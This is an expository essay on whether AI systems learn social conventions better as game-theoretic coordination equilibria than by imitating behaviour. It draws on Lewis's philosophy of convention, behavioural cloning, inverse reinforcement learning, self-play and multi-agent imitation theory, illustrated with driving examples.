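# Can AI systems learn conventions as coordination equilibria rather than as imitated behaviour?

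## What a convention is and two ways to learn one

A convention is a regularity in a group's behaviour that solves a recurring coordination problem and could have been different. Drivers keep left in Britain and right in the United States, and either rule works about as well as long as everyone on the same road follows it. Languages, currencies and dress codes work in a similar way. AI systems that drive, talk or work in teams with people have to fit in with conventions they didn't help create, and engineers have two broad ways to make this happen. They can have the system copy what people do. Or they can give it the structure of the coordination problem, so that it treats the local practice as one of several solutions and observes people to find out which one they use. The two kinds of system may behave identically on a familiar road. It is an open question whether the second kind is better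 at applying norms in situations that nobody demonstrated, and philosophers, experimenters and machine-learning researchers have each worked on parts of it.

### The two-driver game

Two cars meet on a narrow road. Each driver has to pick left or right without knowing what the other will pick. If both go to their own left, or both to their own right, they pass safely and each gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise they collide and each gets 0. In the table, driver A's payoff comes first.

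| | B goes left | B goes right |
|---|---|---|
| A goes left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A goes right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game, in which each party does best by matching or complementing what the others do, and there is more than one way to coordinate. A dropped phone call requires complementary actions, since it resumes only if one person calls back and the other waits.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for whatever the player has observed. In the two-driver game, it is little more than a choice of left or right, but for a real car it has to cover every position, speed and view of the traffic. A best response is a policy that gets the highest reward given the other players' policies. Suppose A thinks B will go left with probability *p*. Going left then gives A an average reward of *p*, and going right gives 1 − *p*, so left is A's best response whenever *p* is above one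 half.

A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing only its own. Both drivers keeping left is one equilibrium, and both keeping right is another. In a third, each driver picks a side by tossing a fair coin. Each then crashes half the time whichever side they choose, so neither gains by switching.

The payoffs don't favour left over right. A driver who understands the game perfectly knows to match the other car, but still needs some evidence about what other drivers do to choose a side.

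### Lewis's definition

The philosopher David Lewis built what is still the standard account of convention on games like this one. Lewis (1969), in *Convention*, began with eleven examples, among them drivers on a winding two-lane road, campers looking for firewood and guests choosing what to wear to a party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the definition he arrived at. Take a regularity R in how the members of a population act in some recurring situation. R is a convention if and only if five conditions hold in every instance of that situation, and it is common knowledge in the population that they hold:

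1. Everyone conforms to R. (Lewis later allowed for occasional exceptions.)
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has approximately the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. This keeps out situations in which conflict of interest dominates.
4. Everyone prefers that all conform to R, provided that at least all but one do.
5. Some other regularity R′ exists, incompatible with R, and everyone would prefer that all conform to R′ provided that at least all but one did. This is the sense in which a convention is arbitrary.

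Common knowledge means, roughly, that everyone knows the thing, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on upwards.

The fourth condition requires what Lewis calls a coordination equilibrium, which is stricter than a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no one would have done better by acting differently himself. In a coordination equilibrium, no one would have done better if any one person, himself included, had acted differently. Lewis gives the example of a party where everyone dresses alike, but many of the guests are nasty people who would enjoy sneering at a badly dressed minority. No guest wants to change his own clothes, so the uniform dress is a Nash equilibrium, but it is not a coordination equilibrium because the nasty guests wish a few of the others had dressed badly. Mutual confession in the prisoner's dilemma is also only a Nash equilibrium, since neither prisoner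 gains by going silent alone, but each would gain if the other went silent.

Keeping left passes the stricter test because, if everyone does it, I don't want to drift to the right and I don't want you to either. A newcomer to a convention can therefore expect the people already following it to want him to get it right, which a Nash equilibrium doesn't guarantee. Lewis also required a coordination problem to have at least two "proper" coordination equilibria, in which each person strictly prefers his own action given what the others do. The coin-tossing drivers are not in a proper equilibrium, since each is indifferent between the two sides.

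Critics have disputed nearly every clause of the definition, including how much the participants must understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Tyler Burge's example of an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argued that their language is still conventional, and that its arbitrariness depends on their situation rather than on what they believe. Lewis took the opposite view in a related case. He held that a child who conforms without any reason for conforming is not a party to the convention and is not fully competent in the language. If Burge is right, many people follow conventions without seeing them as one solution among several, and a machine that did the same would be no different from them in that respect. It would still be an open question whether seeing the alternatives helps anyone act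 well in a new case.

### When the equilibria are not equally good

Left and right are interchangeable, but the solutions to many coordination games differ in what they pay and in how much they risk. The usual example is the stag hunt, which comes from Rousseau. Two hunters can each go after a stag or a hare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives these payoffs:

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
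|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| A hunts hare | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Hunting stag together gives each of them twice as much, but hunting hare is safe because a hare hunter gets to eat no matter what the other does. If A thinks B will hunt stag with probability *p*, hunting stag is worth 2*p* to A on average and hunting hare is worth 1 for certain, so A should hunt stag only when *p* is above one half.

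Joining the hunt is harder to justify with more hunters, because in Rousseau's story a single deserter lets the stag escape. With nine companions, each of whom stays independently with probability *q*, the hunt is worth joining only if 2*q*⁹ is greater than 1, which means *q* has to be above roughly 0.93. A heavier penalty for taking the risk alone also raises the confidence a player needs. Lewis describes a two-person game in which the payoff is 3 for succeeding together at the risky option, −26 for trying it alone and 1 for settling together on the safe option. A player needs more than 0.9 confidence that the other will choose the risky option before it is worth trying.

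In a stag hunt, a group can stay at the worse equilibrium, where everyone hunts hare, for a long time even when everyone behaves sensibly. A newcomer who worked out the best joint outcome and played his part in it would hunt stag among hare hunters and catch nothing. Even when one equilibrium is better for everyone, he has to find out which one the group plays.

Lewis said that hare hunting counts as a convention. Seumas Miller, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, said that it cannot be one on Lewis's definition, because a hare hunter does not care what the other hunter hunts. The disagreement seems to come from a change in the definition's wording. Lewis made his remark under an early version, which required a proper coordination equilibrium. Joint hare hunting is one, because nobody would be better off if either hunter switched. The fourth condition of the final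 version requires people to prefer that the others conform, and a hare hunter is indifferent. The payoffs and equilibria are the same under both versions.

### Conventions and norms

A norm is a shared standard of what a group permits or requires, and groups often enforce it with disapproval or punishment. Some norms are conventions and some are not. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes them by the kind of game involved. Conventions such as traffic rules solve coordination games, where following the rule does not conflict with self-interest. What she calls social norms, such as fairness or returning favours, belong to "mixed-motive" games, in which people could gain jointly but each has some temptation to cheat. On her account, a social norm turns such a game into a coordination game, as long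 as each person expects enough of the others to follow it. According to a review of her later book *Norms in the Wild* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, keeping to one side of the road may need only the expectation that others will do so, whereas a social norm may also need the expectation that they will react badly to a breach. The categories overlap in practice. Police fine people for driving on the wrong side, but Lewis pointed out that if everyone else drove on the left, he would too, whether or not there was a highway patrol.

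### Two learners and what each receives

*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) poses the learning problem in a way that makes the contrast exact. An agent is about to join a group that already has a convention. Before joining, it receives a set *D* of observations, each pairing a state *s* (the situation a group member was in) with the action *a* the member took.

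An imitator is a learner that fits its behaviour to observed behaviour without using the payoffs of the game. It receives *D* and nothing else. The usual method is behavioural cloning: training a policy to predict the action a demonstrator took in each observed state. Write π*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) for the probability that the policy of group member *i* gives to action *a* in state *s*, and *Dᵢ* for the observations of that member. Cloning looks for the policies that make the observed actions most probable:

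$$\max_{\pi} \; \sum_i \sum_{(s,a)\in D_i} \log \pi_i(s,a)$$

An equilibrium learner assumes that the group plays some equilibrium of a known game and works out which one. It receives *D* together with the game: the possible states and actions, how actions change the state, and what each outcome pays each player. In practice "the game" usually means a simulator with a reward function that somebody has written. In its ideal form, the equilibrium learner maximises the same sum under one added constraint:

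$$\pi_i \in BR(\pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } i$$

Here *BR* stands for best response and π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone except *i*. The learner considers only sets of policies in which each is a best response to the rest, picks the set that best explains the data, and plays its own policy from that set. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that solving this exactly soon becomes intractable as games grow, so working systems approximate it.

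Suppose both learners have watched ten cars keep left on straight roads, and each then comes to a roundabout. The imitator has no examples of roundabouts, so what it does depends on how its neural network happens to extend the pattern from straight roads. The equilibrium learner can work out which equilibria of the whole driving game include keeping left on straight roads, and what cars do at roundabouts in each. If cars go round in the same direction in all of them, it can infer which way to go. If they go clockwise in some and anticlockwise in others, it needs more observations to decide.

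The two definitions concern what information a learner uses and leave open how it works internally. A network trained to copy an enormous amount of behaviour might end up acting just as an equilibrium player would, but by these definitions it would still be an imitator.

A third method, self-play, uses the game but no information about the group. Agents train with copies of themselves or with fixed training partners, and improve by trial and error on the payoffs. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, observe that if self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium. Which equilibrium it reaches can be an accident of the training run. Researchers expose this with cross-play, testing agents with partners from separate training runs. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) illustrates the problem with what is in effect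 the two-driver game. Robots that learn by self-play to swerve past each other settle at random on left or right, so robots from different runs crash half the time. Lerer and Peysakhovich call two conventions incompatible when it is not an equilibrium for one player to follow the first while the rest follow the second. According to *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), self-play generally produces arbitrary conventions that work only among agents that trained together.

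An equilibrium learner needs both the game and the group's behaviour, whereas self-play uses only the game and cloning uses only the behaviour. Any advantage it may have over these methods therefore requires more information than either of them uses.

### Three kinds of new situation

"Generalising to new situations" can mean at least three things, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

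A new state is a position in the same game that the data don't cover, like the roundabout above. The payoffs and the other drivers are the same.

In a new game, the payoffs or rules have changed, for example because a ditch now runs along the left side of the road or the lanes run the other way. An equilibrium learner that receives the new payoffs can work out the new equilibria. But it has only observed the old game, so it still has to decide which new equilibrium corresponds to the old one. That choice depends on precedent and on which options stand out.

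A new partner is an unfamiliar individual or group. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. A driver who didn't know about the change would have faced the same roads and the same payoffs, but everyone else would have been at the other equilibrium. He could have worked out from the game that driving on the right was a possible convention, but he would have had to see the traffic or hear from another person to learn that it was now the practice.

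A recent driving experiment shows why it matters which of these a test has varied. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) cloned a policy from recordings of traffic in Singapore, where people drive on the left, and ran it in a simulation of Boston. It failed to reach its goal in 63.3% of attempts. In one failed attempt, a car kept left, entered the oncoming lane and hit another car head-on after 3.6 seconds. The researchers then trained the policy further by self-play on a map of Boston, using no recordings of Boston drivers and penalising the policy for straying too far from the cloned original. The failure rate fell to 13.6%.

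That is a large gain in what is mainly a new game. The map already contained the direction of traffic, so the result isn't evidence that self-play can discover which side a group drives on. It also shows little about new partners, since a single policy drove every moving car in the main tests. The figures reflect much besides the side of the road, because the two cities differ in their road layouts and more than half of the original failures were cars that ran out of time. Wang and colleagues say that local driving culture and social conventions remain hard to capture from a map alone.

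### The case for equilibrium learning

The claim that an equilibrium learner will carry norms into new situations better than an imitator rests on four premises.

1. Many norms are equilibria of coordination games. Lerer and Peysakhovich list which side of the road to drive on, who gives way when walking, what counts as polite, which language to speak and how a team divides its tasks.

2. A learner that knows this needs few observations to find the group's equilibrium. The reason Lerer and Peysakhovich give is that a game typically has far fewer equilibria than possible combinations of policies, so each observation rules out a larger share of what remains. In the two-driver game, one sighting of a car that keeps left is enough to choose between the two conventions.

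3. The same knowledge tells the learner what to do in situations it has not observed. An equilibrium gives every player an action in every state, including states that never came up in the data, so a learner that has identified the equilibrium has also filled in the gaps.

4. A learner of behaviour alone lacks this knowledge. It has a record of what people did in certain states, without the payoffs that made those actions worth taking or the alternatives that would have served as well.

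## What imitation learns and what it leaves out

According to premise 4, a learner that has only a record of behaviour lacks something it needs in new situations. This is easy to believe of a system that only copies actions, but some imitation learning methods recover much more than that. Some philosophers and AI researchers also think that convention is mostly copying.

### Copying actions

In a game small enough to list every state in a table, behavioural cloning comes down to counting. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, give the solution as

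$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)} \;\text{ if } N(s) > 0, \qquad \hat\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{|A|} \;\text{ otherwise,}$$

where *N*(*s*) is the number of times state *s* appears in the data, *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the demonstrator took action *a* there, and |*A*| is the number of available actions. If ten cars reached a junction and nine gave way, the clone gives way with probability 0.9. In a state that nobody visited, it picks at random. A neural network will usually do better than that by extending the pattern from similar states, but the loss function contains no term for states outside the data, so training does nothing to check the extension.

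A clone's own mistakes lead it into unseen states. If a car drifts slightly towards the kerb, it reaches a position that careful drivers rarely occupy, so the clone's next prediction is less reliable and the car may drift further. Suppose a clone errs on average once in a thousand steps on familiar ground and never recovers from its first error, losing one point for that step and every later one. It loses 4.9 points on average over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the length of the drive almost quadruples the loss. A clone that recovered immediately from each error would lose an average of 0.1 points over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200.

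If ε is the error rate on the demonstrator's states and *H* is the number of steps, the loss can grow as ε*H*². In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) prove this bound for cloned groups as well as single agents, and note that the problem affects every method that learns only from a fixed set of recordings. One remedy is to have the demonstrator show what to do in the states the learner strays into. The loss then grows only in proportion to *H*, provided that the learner can recover from any single mistake without a large loss, which is not true of a car crash.

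Behavioural cloning can handle new states that resemble the recorded ones. It has no general way to handle a new game, because it is trained without the payoffs and changing them doesn't alter its policy. It also needs new recordings for a new group of partners.

### Inferring goals

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function under which the observed behaviour makes sense, then trains a policy to earn that reward. Tang and colleagues describe it as a contest between two procedures. One searches for the reward on which the demonstrator most outscores the learner, and the other improves the learner on that reward. Because the learner practises in a simulator, it trains on the situations its own mistakes lead to, and its loss grows as ε*H* instead of ε*H*². However, the method has to solve a hard reinforcement learning problem repeatedly.

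This learner is still an imitator as defined earlier, since nobody gives it the payoffs, but it guesses them. Guessing helps it in new states and sometimes in new games. For example, if it has worked out that drivers want to arrive quickly without damaging the car, it can apply the same goal to a road with a ditch along one side.

The guess is much less safe when the value of an action depends on what other people do. Suppose the learner has watched ten cars keep left. A reward for being on the left explains the recordings perfectly, but so does a reward for being on the same side as everyone else, and nothing in British traffic distinguishes the two. After Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, a car with the first reward would have driven into oncoming traffic, while a car with the second would have moved over. An engineer could rule out the first reward by allowing only rewards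 that concern collisions and delays, but would then be supplying a good part of the coordination problem by hand.

### Learning to copy quickly

*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023; preprint *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, 2022) describes a more flexible kind of imitation. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent in GoalCycle3D, a simulated world where it earns reward by visiting goals in the right order. The order varies and the agent isn't told what it is, but an expert may be there to follow. The researchers then froze the network's weights and tested the agent on tasks it had never seen. Within a single episode, it followed the expert and could recall what the expert had shown it. DeepMind's overview *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) reports that the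 agent could pick up a new behaviour from one human demonstration, although its training had included no human data.

Ordinary cloning adjusts a network to fit one set of demonstrators. This agent had learned copying as a skill, so a new demonstrator could change its behaviour without further training. That is an advance on cloning when the agent meets new partners, and it answers a common complaint that imitators are stuck with the habits in their data. The skill also carries over to new layouts of the same kind of world, but in a new game the agent needs to watch somebody who already plays it well.

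The agent learned to copy because copying had earned it rewards over many training tasks, so payoffs shaped the skill even though the agent didn't need them to use it. The order of the goals also isn't a convention, because the reward comes from the world and would be the same without the expert, whereas keeping left benefits a driver only because other drivers do it. The experiment shows that a network can learn to adopt a local practice from one example, but it doesn't test whether the network can distinguish an arbitrary practice from a necessary one.

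### When other people can respond

Tang and colleagues identify a weakness in imitation that appears only with several agents. They consider a mediator, such as a navigation app, that recommends an action to each member of a group. The learner has recordings of an expert mediator and has to replace it. Write σ for the learner's recommendations, σ_E for the expert's, and *Jᵢ*(σ) for the average total payoff to agent *i* when everyone follows σ. The usual measure of success is the value gap:

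$$\text{value gap} = \max_i \big( J_i(\sigma_E) - J_i(\sigma) \big)$$

It compares how well people do under the two mediators on the assumption that they all obey. But a driver may ignore the app if another route looks better. Let φᵢ be some way for agent *i* to depart from the recommendations while the others follow them. The regret of a mediator is the most that any agent could gain by departing:

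$$R(\sigma) = \max_i \max_{\phi_i} \big( J_i(\sigma, \phi_i) - J_i(\sigma) \big), \qquad \text{regret gap} = R(\sigma) - R(\sigma_E)$$

When regret is zero, the group is in a correlated equilibrium, a concept related to Nash equilibrium in which no agent gains by ignoring its private recommendation. Tang and colleagues prove that the two gaps are equal when there is only one agent. That equality may explain why researchers could ignore the difference for so long.

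A small example shows how the gaps can occur separately. Drivers A and B regularly meet at a one-lane bridge. By local convention, A waits and B crosses first. If A drives onto the bridge first, B can refuse to move and force A to reverse, or he can back off.

| What happens | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A waits, B crosses | 1 | 2 |
| A barges in, B holds his ground | 0 | 1 |
| A barges in, B backs off | 3 | 0 |

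The real B would hold his ground, so A waits in every recording. If we clone both drivers from these recordings, the clones behave exactly as the originals did and earn the same payoffs, 1 for A and 2 for B, so the value gap is zero. But the clone of B has no data on what to do when A barges in, so under the counting rule it yields or holds its ground with equal probability. A driver who barges in against this clone earns 1.5 on average, which is 0.5 more than she earns by waiting, whereas she would have earned nothing against the real B. The regret gap is therefore 0.5 per meeting, or 5 over ten meetings, and adding more recordings in which A always waits would not change it.

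An equilibrium learner that knows the payoffs can do better with the same recordings. If B holds his ground with probability *h*, barging in is worth 3(1 − *h*) to A. Waiting makes sense for A only if that is no more than 1, so *h* must be at least two thirds. The learner can infer this from A's behaviour without seeing B challenged. If it also assumes that B will act in his own interest once A is on the bridge, it can conclude that B always holds his ground, which gets him 1 rather than 0. This seems to me the clearest case for premise 4, because when the threat of a bad reaction keeps people to a norm, the reaction rarely appears in the data.

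Tang and colleagues use a more extreme example in their proof. Their learner takes the same action as the expert in every state the expert visits, yet its regret is *H* − 2, or 98 in a game of 100 steps, while the expert's is zero. The whole difference comes from one state the expert never enters. The two players in that game receive the same rewards, so a player who exploited the learner's mistake would make both better off. High regret means people have a reason to abandon an arrangement, which makes it less stable but doesn't necessarily harm them. At the bridge it does harm B, whose average payoff falls from 2 to 0.5.

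Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't remove the problem. By practising in a simulator, the learner can find out where its own actions lead, but not how the expert would have responded if someone else had broken the convention.

### How much data would be enough

Tang and colleagues give two conditions under which an imitator can close the regret gap. The first is coverage, which requires the expert to visit every state with at least some probability β. Plain cloning then has an error bound proportional to 1/β, so a state that makes up a thousandth of the expert's experience can multiply the error a thousandfold. A method that gives more weight to the states a deviating agent would reach removes this factor. The second condition is that the learner can ask the expert what to do after each possible deviation. Both of their algorithms run through every possible deviation, and the number of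 deviations grows exponentially with the number of states.

Freihaut, Viano and colleagues later made the conditions more exact for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and the recorded players are in a Nash equilibrium. They measure the Nash gap, the total the two players could gain by switching to best responses. The data need to cover only the states that a player would reach by exploiting the clone. A coefficient *C* compares how often these states come up during exploitation with how often they come up in the data. If *C* is finite, the guaranteed bound on the gap shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings, so four times as much data halves it. If *C* is infinite, there are games in which the gap never shrinks, even with unlimited recordings and full knowledge of how actions change the state.

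Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, found that a clone can still be exploited even if its training data covers the states a rational opponent would reach. Their counterexample has three states. In the first, player 2 chooses which of the other two comes next. One is harmless to him, and the other is a version of the guessing game matching pennies that favours player 1. Player 2 never chooses the guessing game in equilibrium, so the recordings contain no play from it. Against a clone of player 1, however, he can choose it and win, because the clone has no data on how to play there. To prevent this, the data would have to cover states that only an irrational opponent would enter against the real player 1.

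The same paper also shows that no method that learns only from fixed recordings can improve on the rate at which cloning's error falls with more data, though one might beat cloning by a constant factor. Querying the expert does remove the coverage condition, and the new algorithm needs far fewer queries than the one in the earlier paper. Under the algorithms' guarantees, halving the error takes four times as many queries with the new algorithm and 256 times as many with the old one.

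Two papers from February 2026 continue this work. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) concludes that matching the experts' play perfectly guarantees a meaningful limit on the Nash gap only if the learner matches actions as well as states and the experts visit every state. It also gives a continuity condition, related to whether some strategies dominate others, that limits how far an opponent can exploit an imperfect clone. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) extends the analysis to games in which payoffs and transitions depend linearly on a set of features. The experts should then need to visit fewer states, because the learner can apply data from one state to others with similar features.

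In all of these results, the learner doesn't know the payoffs. A learner that knew them in the three-state game could work out how to play matching pennies without seeing anyone do it. The theorems therefore support premise 4 fairly directly, but they narrow it to behaviour away from the equilibrium path, which the imitator can't recover. On the path, the imitator can do as well as the people it copies.

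They also expose a weakness in premise 3, the claim that an equilibrium learner can fill in the states it hasn't seen. Unlike in two-player games of pure conflict, equilibria in coordination games can have different values, and a player can't always safely combine parts of different ones. Several equilibria may agree on every state in the data and differ elsewhere. For example, cars may go clockwise around the roundabout in some equilibria and anticlockwise in others.

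Imitation also has a practical defence, because the theorems assume experts who play an equilibrium exactly, and real people don't. Some drivers barge onto bridges and others honk at them, so large datasets of human behaviour include some breaches and the reactions to them. *Matching Multiple Experts* suggests adding examples of suboptimal play to the demonstrations for much the same reason. I expect ordinary human error to fill less of the gap in what imitation learns when people hardly ever break the norm.

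### Predicting play in a changed game

Another way to strengthen imitation is to infer the payoffs of a whole group at once. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) does this with a counterpart of inverse reinforcement learning for groups. A player in a game can't simply maximise its own reward, because it must also guess what the others will do, so the method treats observed play as roughly an equilibrium under unknown payoffs. These payoffs depend on features of the outcomes, such as delay or damage.

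Every action that people passed up is then evidence, since switching to it presumably wouldn't have gained them much. The method measures these regrets and looks for a prediction of joint behaviour under which nobody would have more regret than the people in the data. Many predictions usually pass this test, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds the fewest assumptions beyond what the regrets require. It also recovers a reward function, which makes it relevant to a new game. If drivers have shown how much delay they will accept to avoid scraping a wheel, a learner can use that trade-off on a road with a ditch, while a clone would keep driving where drivers drove before the ditch was there.

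Estimating the regrets takes a moderate amount of data. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell's 2013 version of *Computational Rationalization* bounds the number of observed plays needed. For a given set of payoff weights and a hundred possible deviations, about 400 plays are enough to estimate every regret to within a tenth of its range with 95% confidence. With ten thousand possible deviations, the number rises only to somewhat over 600.

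This learner complicates premise 4 because it estimates the payoffs from behaviour. It does this by assuming that the people it watches are responding to one another, which is most of what distinguishes an equilibrium learner. But Waugh and colleagues worked with games in which everyone makes a single choice at the same time, and driving is a long sequence of choices. The learner also faces the usual problem of deciding which equilibrium of the new game corresponds to the old practice. Choosing the one with the highest entropy doesn't help, since in the two-driver game that is the equilibrium in which both drivers toss coins.

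### Conventions without reasoning

Everything so far has assumed that a learner ought to know why a convention holds. The philosopher Ruth Millikan's *Language conventions made simple* (1998) gives an account of convention that doesn't require this knowledge. She defines a natural convention as a pattern that people reproduce and that spreads partly because of precedent, rather than, for example, because it is intrinsically better than the alternatives. Her definition doesn't mention anyone's preferences or expectations. *Ruth G. Millikan's Conventionalism and Law* (Matczak, 2022) says that Lewis thinks conventions work because people generally obey them, and that Millikan reverses this explanation.

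In many of Millikan's examples, a leader produces the visible part of a familiar pattern and a follower completes it. In the United States, a householder raises the flag on her mailbox to show there are letters inside, and the postman stops to collect them. Neither has to think about what the other believes. On Millikan's account, a cloned postman who had learned to stop at raised flags would be following the convention in full. Her account can also handle some new cases. Matczak, drawing on the philosopher François Recanati, explains that people can compare a new situation as a whole with earlier ones and, if it seems relevantly similar, act as before without formulating a rule.

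Millikan is probably right that much ordinary convention works like this, and if so, an imitator isn't a defective participant just because it imitates. Her account is less helpful in explaining how a newcomer gets the pattern right. *Conventions and belief-desire psychology*, a reply to her work, objects that a disposition to conform is not enough, since people also have to learn what a convention requires of them. It also reports an objection from the psychologist Michael Tomasello that favours copying, since he doubts that mutual adjustment by trial and error produces anything conventional and thinks that imitative learning fits "the weight of precedent" better. An argument from the economist Robert Sugden, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is harder for an artificial copier to meet. He argues that two people can extend the same run of precedents in different ways, and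 that they coordinate only if they share standards for which patterns to continue. People may get such standards from a common psychology and upbringing, but a network trained on their behaviour isn't guaranteed to have them.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), by Joel Leibo and colleagues, explains much of human social behaviour as pattern completion. People recognise the situation and their role in it, then do what someone like them would do in such a situation, without needing to calculate the reward for each action. On this view, it isn't obvious that large language models can't follow norms, since they also complete patterns.

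The theory suggests a good reply to the coverage problem: people write about breaches as well as committing them. A network trained on text could learn from a driving manual, a novel or an angry letter what happens to someone who barges onto a bridge, even if the traffic recordings contain no such case. But this helps only with norms that people have discussed. Pattern completion also has trouble when two patterns fit the situation equally well, or when a change in the payoffs has made the familiar pattern a bad one. Whether the network then follows the old behaviour or the way people reason about changed circumstances depends on its training and can't be predicted from the theory alone.

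The most concrete evidence that conventions can form without explicit reasoning comes from a simulation in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020). The simulation placed 24 agents in a grid world where they ate berries and could replant them in other colours. Each agent earned 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Berries ripened faster when more of them had the same colour, so the group did best by settling on one colour, but the agents had different favourites. The agents were "model-free" learners, meaning that they gradually adjusted how much they valued actions based on their own rewards and had no model of the game to plan with.

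Conventions still formed, and in longer runs the population sometimes switched from one to another. Some agents worked towards a colour that wasn't their favourite. But coordination was far from perfect. Once about 58% of the berries were the same colour, agents preferred eating to planting and left the rest of the planting to others. With several competing groups, success depended on one group being large enough to get a colour started. When the field began with yellow berries and all the agents preferred red, they neither established red nor pursued it strongly.

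The simulation is good evidence against the idea that a population must understand a coordination problem to solve it. It is weaker evidence for imitation, because the agents learned from payoffs, not from demonstrations. They also aren't equilibrium learners in the sense used here. Köster and colleagues illustrate the limits of habit with David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat who have found a common stroke by practice. If the wind changes, the rowers have to find a new stroke by trial and error, and they can't switch at once by reasoning about the new conditions. A rower who understood the problem might work out several strokes that would suit the new wind, but he would still need his partner to choose the same one.

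## How a precedent extends to a case it does not cover

Premise 3, that an equilibrium learner can fill in situations it hasn't observed, is harder to support when several equilibria fit the observations equally well. The learner then needs a way to extend a practice from old cases to a new one. Philosophers and economists have studied how people do this when they follow a precedent.

### Too many rules fit the same behaviour

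Lewis thought people keep a convention going mainly by doing what worked last time. Since no two occasions are exactly alike, they must draw an analogy between the new problem and an old one. One of his examples came from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Residents settled on having the original caller ring back while the other person waited.

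Suppose Anna rang Ben yesterday, the line went dead and Anna called back. Today Ben rings Anna and the line goes dead again. Yesterday's call fits both the rule "Anna calls back", which means she should dial now, and the rule "the caller calls back", which means she should wait.

More calls would settle that question but leave many others open. Sugden's *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* connects the problem to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far has been green, but it has also been "grue", a word Goodman invented for things that are green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. In the same way, every restored call in Oberlin fits the rule that the caller rings back until midnight tonight and waits from then on. Lewis's answer was that people all tend to notice the same few analogies, ignore the rest, and expect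 one another to do the same.

The number of rival rules that fit the same precedents grows very quickly as cases differ in more respects. Suppose junctions differ in ten yes-or-no respects, such as whether there is a hill or a kerb, which makes 1,024 types. A learner who has watched 20 types knows which of two drivers gives way at each. There are still 2¹⁰⁰⁴ possible rules for the other 1,004 types, and copying gives no grounds for choosing among them.

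The equilibrium condition helps less than premise 2 suggests. At each type of junction, it rules out both drivers going or both waiting, but it allows either driver to be the one who waits. If what happens at one type of junction has no effect on the payoffs at another, all 2¹⁰⁰⁴ rules are equilibria.

### The first roundabout

Roads connect, so the games that drivers play on them are seldom separate. Suppose a group that keeps left on straight roads builds its first roundabout. Taken alone, the roundabout is the two-driver game again, with clockwise and anticlockwise in place of left and right. Both directions are equilibria, and the payoffs on the roundabout are the same however many cars keep left on straight roads, so a learner that analyses only the roundabout can only guess which direction drivers will take.

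The lane from which drivers enter breaks the tie. A driver arriving from the south keeps left, so she is on the western half of the road, and cars leaving the roundabout use the eastern half.

If the traffic goes clockwise, it passes her road from east to west. A leaving car turns off before it reaches the point where she joins, so the two don't get in each other's way. If the traffic goes anticlockwise, it passes from west to east. A leaving car has to drive past her entrance to reach its exit, and she has to drive past that exit to go round. Both cars need the same stretch of the ring, so one has to wait.

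Let *c* be the average cost of this waiting, somewhere between 0 and 1. If a safe trip on the straight road is worth 1 and a safe trip round the ring is worth 1 minus any delay, each driver earns the following when everyone behaves alike:

| | Everyone goes clockwise | Everyone goes anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps left | 2 | 2 − *c* |
| Everyone keeps right | 2 − *c* | 2 |

Clockwise is better for a group that keeps left, but anticlockwise is still an equilibrium. If everyone else keeps left and goes anticlockwise, a driver who goes clockwise alone has a head-on collision at the roundabout. Her payoff is 1, which is less than the 2 − *c* she would get by going anticlockwise. All four cells of the table are equilibria for the same reason.

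The learner therefore needs two things besides the equilibrium condition to infer "they will go clockwise" from "they keep left". It has to represent the link between the games, which is that the lane a driver uses on the straight road becomes her starting position at the roundabout. It also needs a reason to expect the group to settle on the better of the two remaining equilibria, since groups sometimes settle on the worse one, as in the stag hunt.

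A driver could reach the same answer without thinking about payoffs. A driver who keeps left on a straight road has the middle of the road on her right. If she treats the central island as the middle of the road and keeps it on her right, she goes clockwise. An imitator that happened to represent roads this way would also get it right.

A change in the road layout would distinguish the two learners. Suppose engineers make traffic cross over before the next roundabout, so that cars arrive in the right-hand lane. Clockwise traffic would now be delayed. A learner that represented the link between the games would expect traffic to go anticlockwise, while one that relied on the resemblance between an island and a centre line would still go clockwise. Both would succeed at an ordinary roundabout, so success there is weak evidence that a learner has understood the convention.

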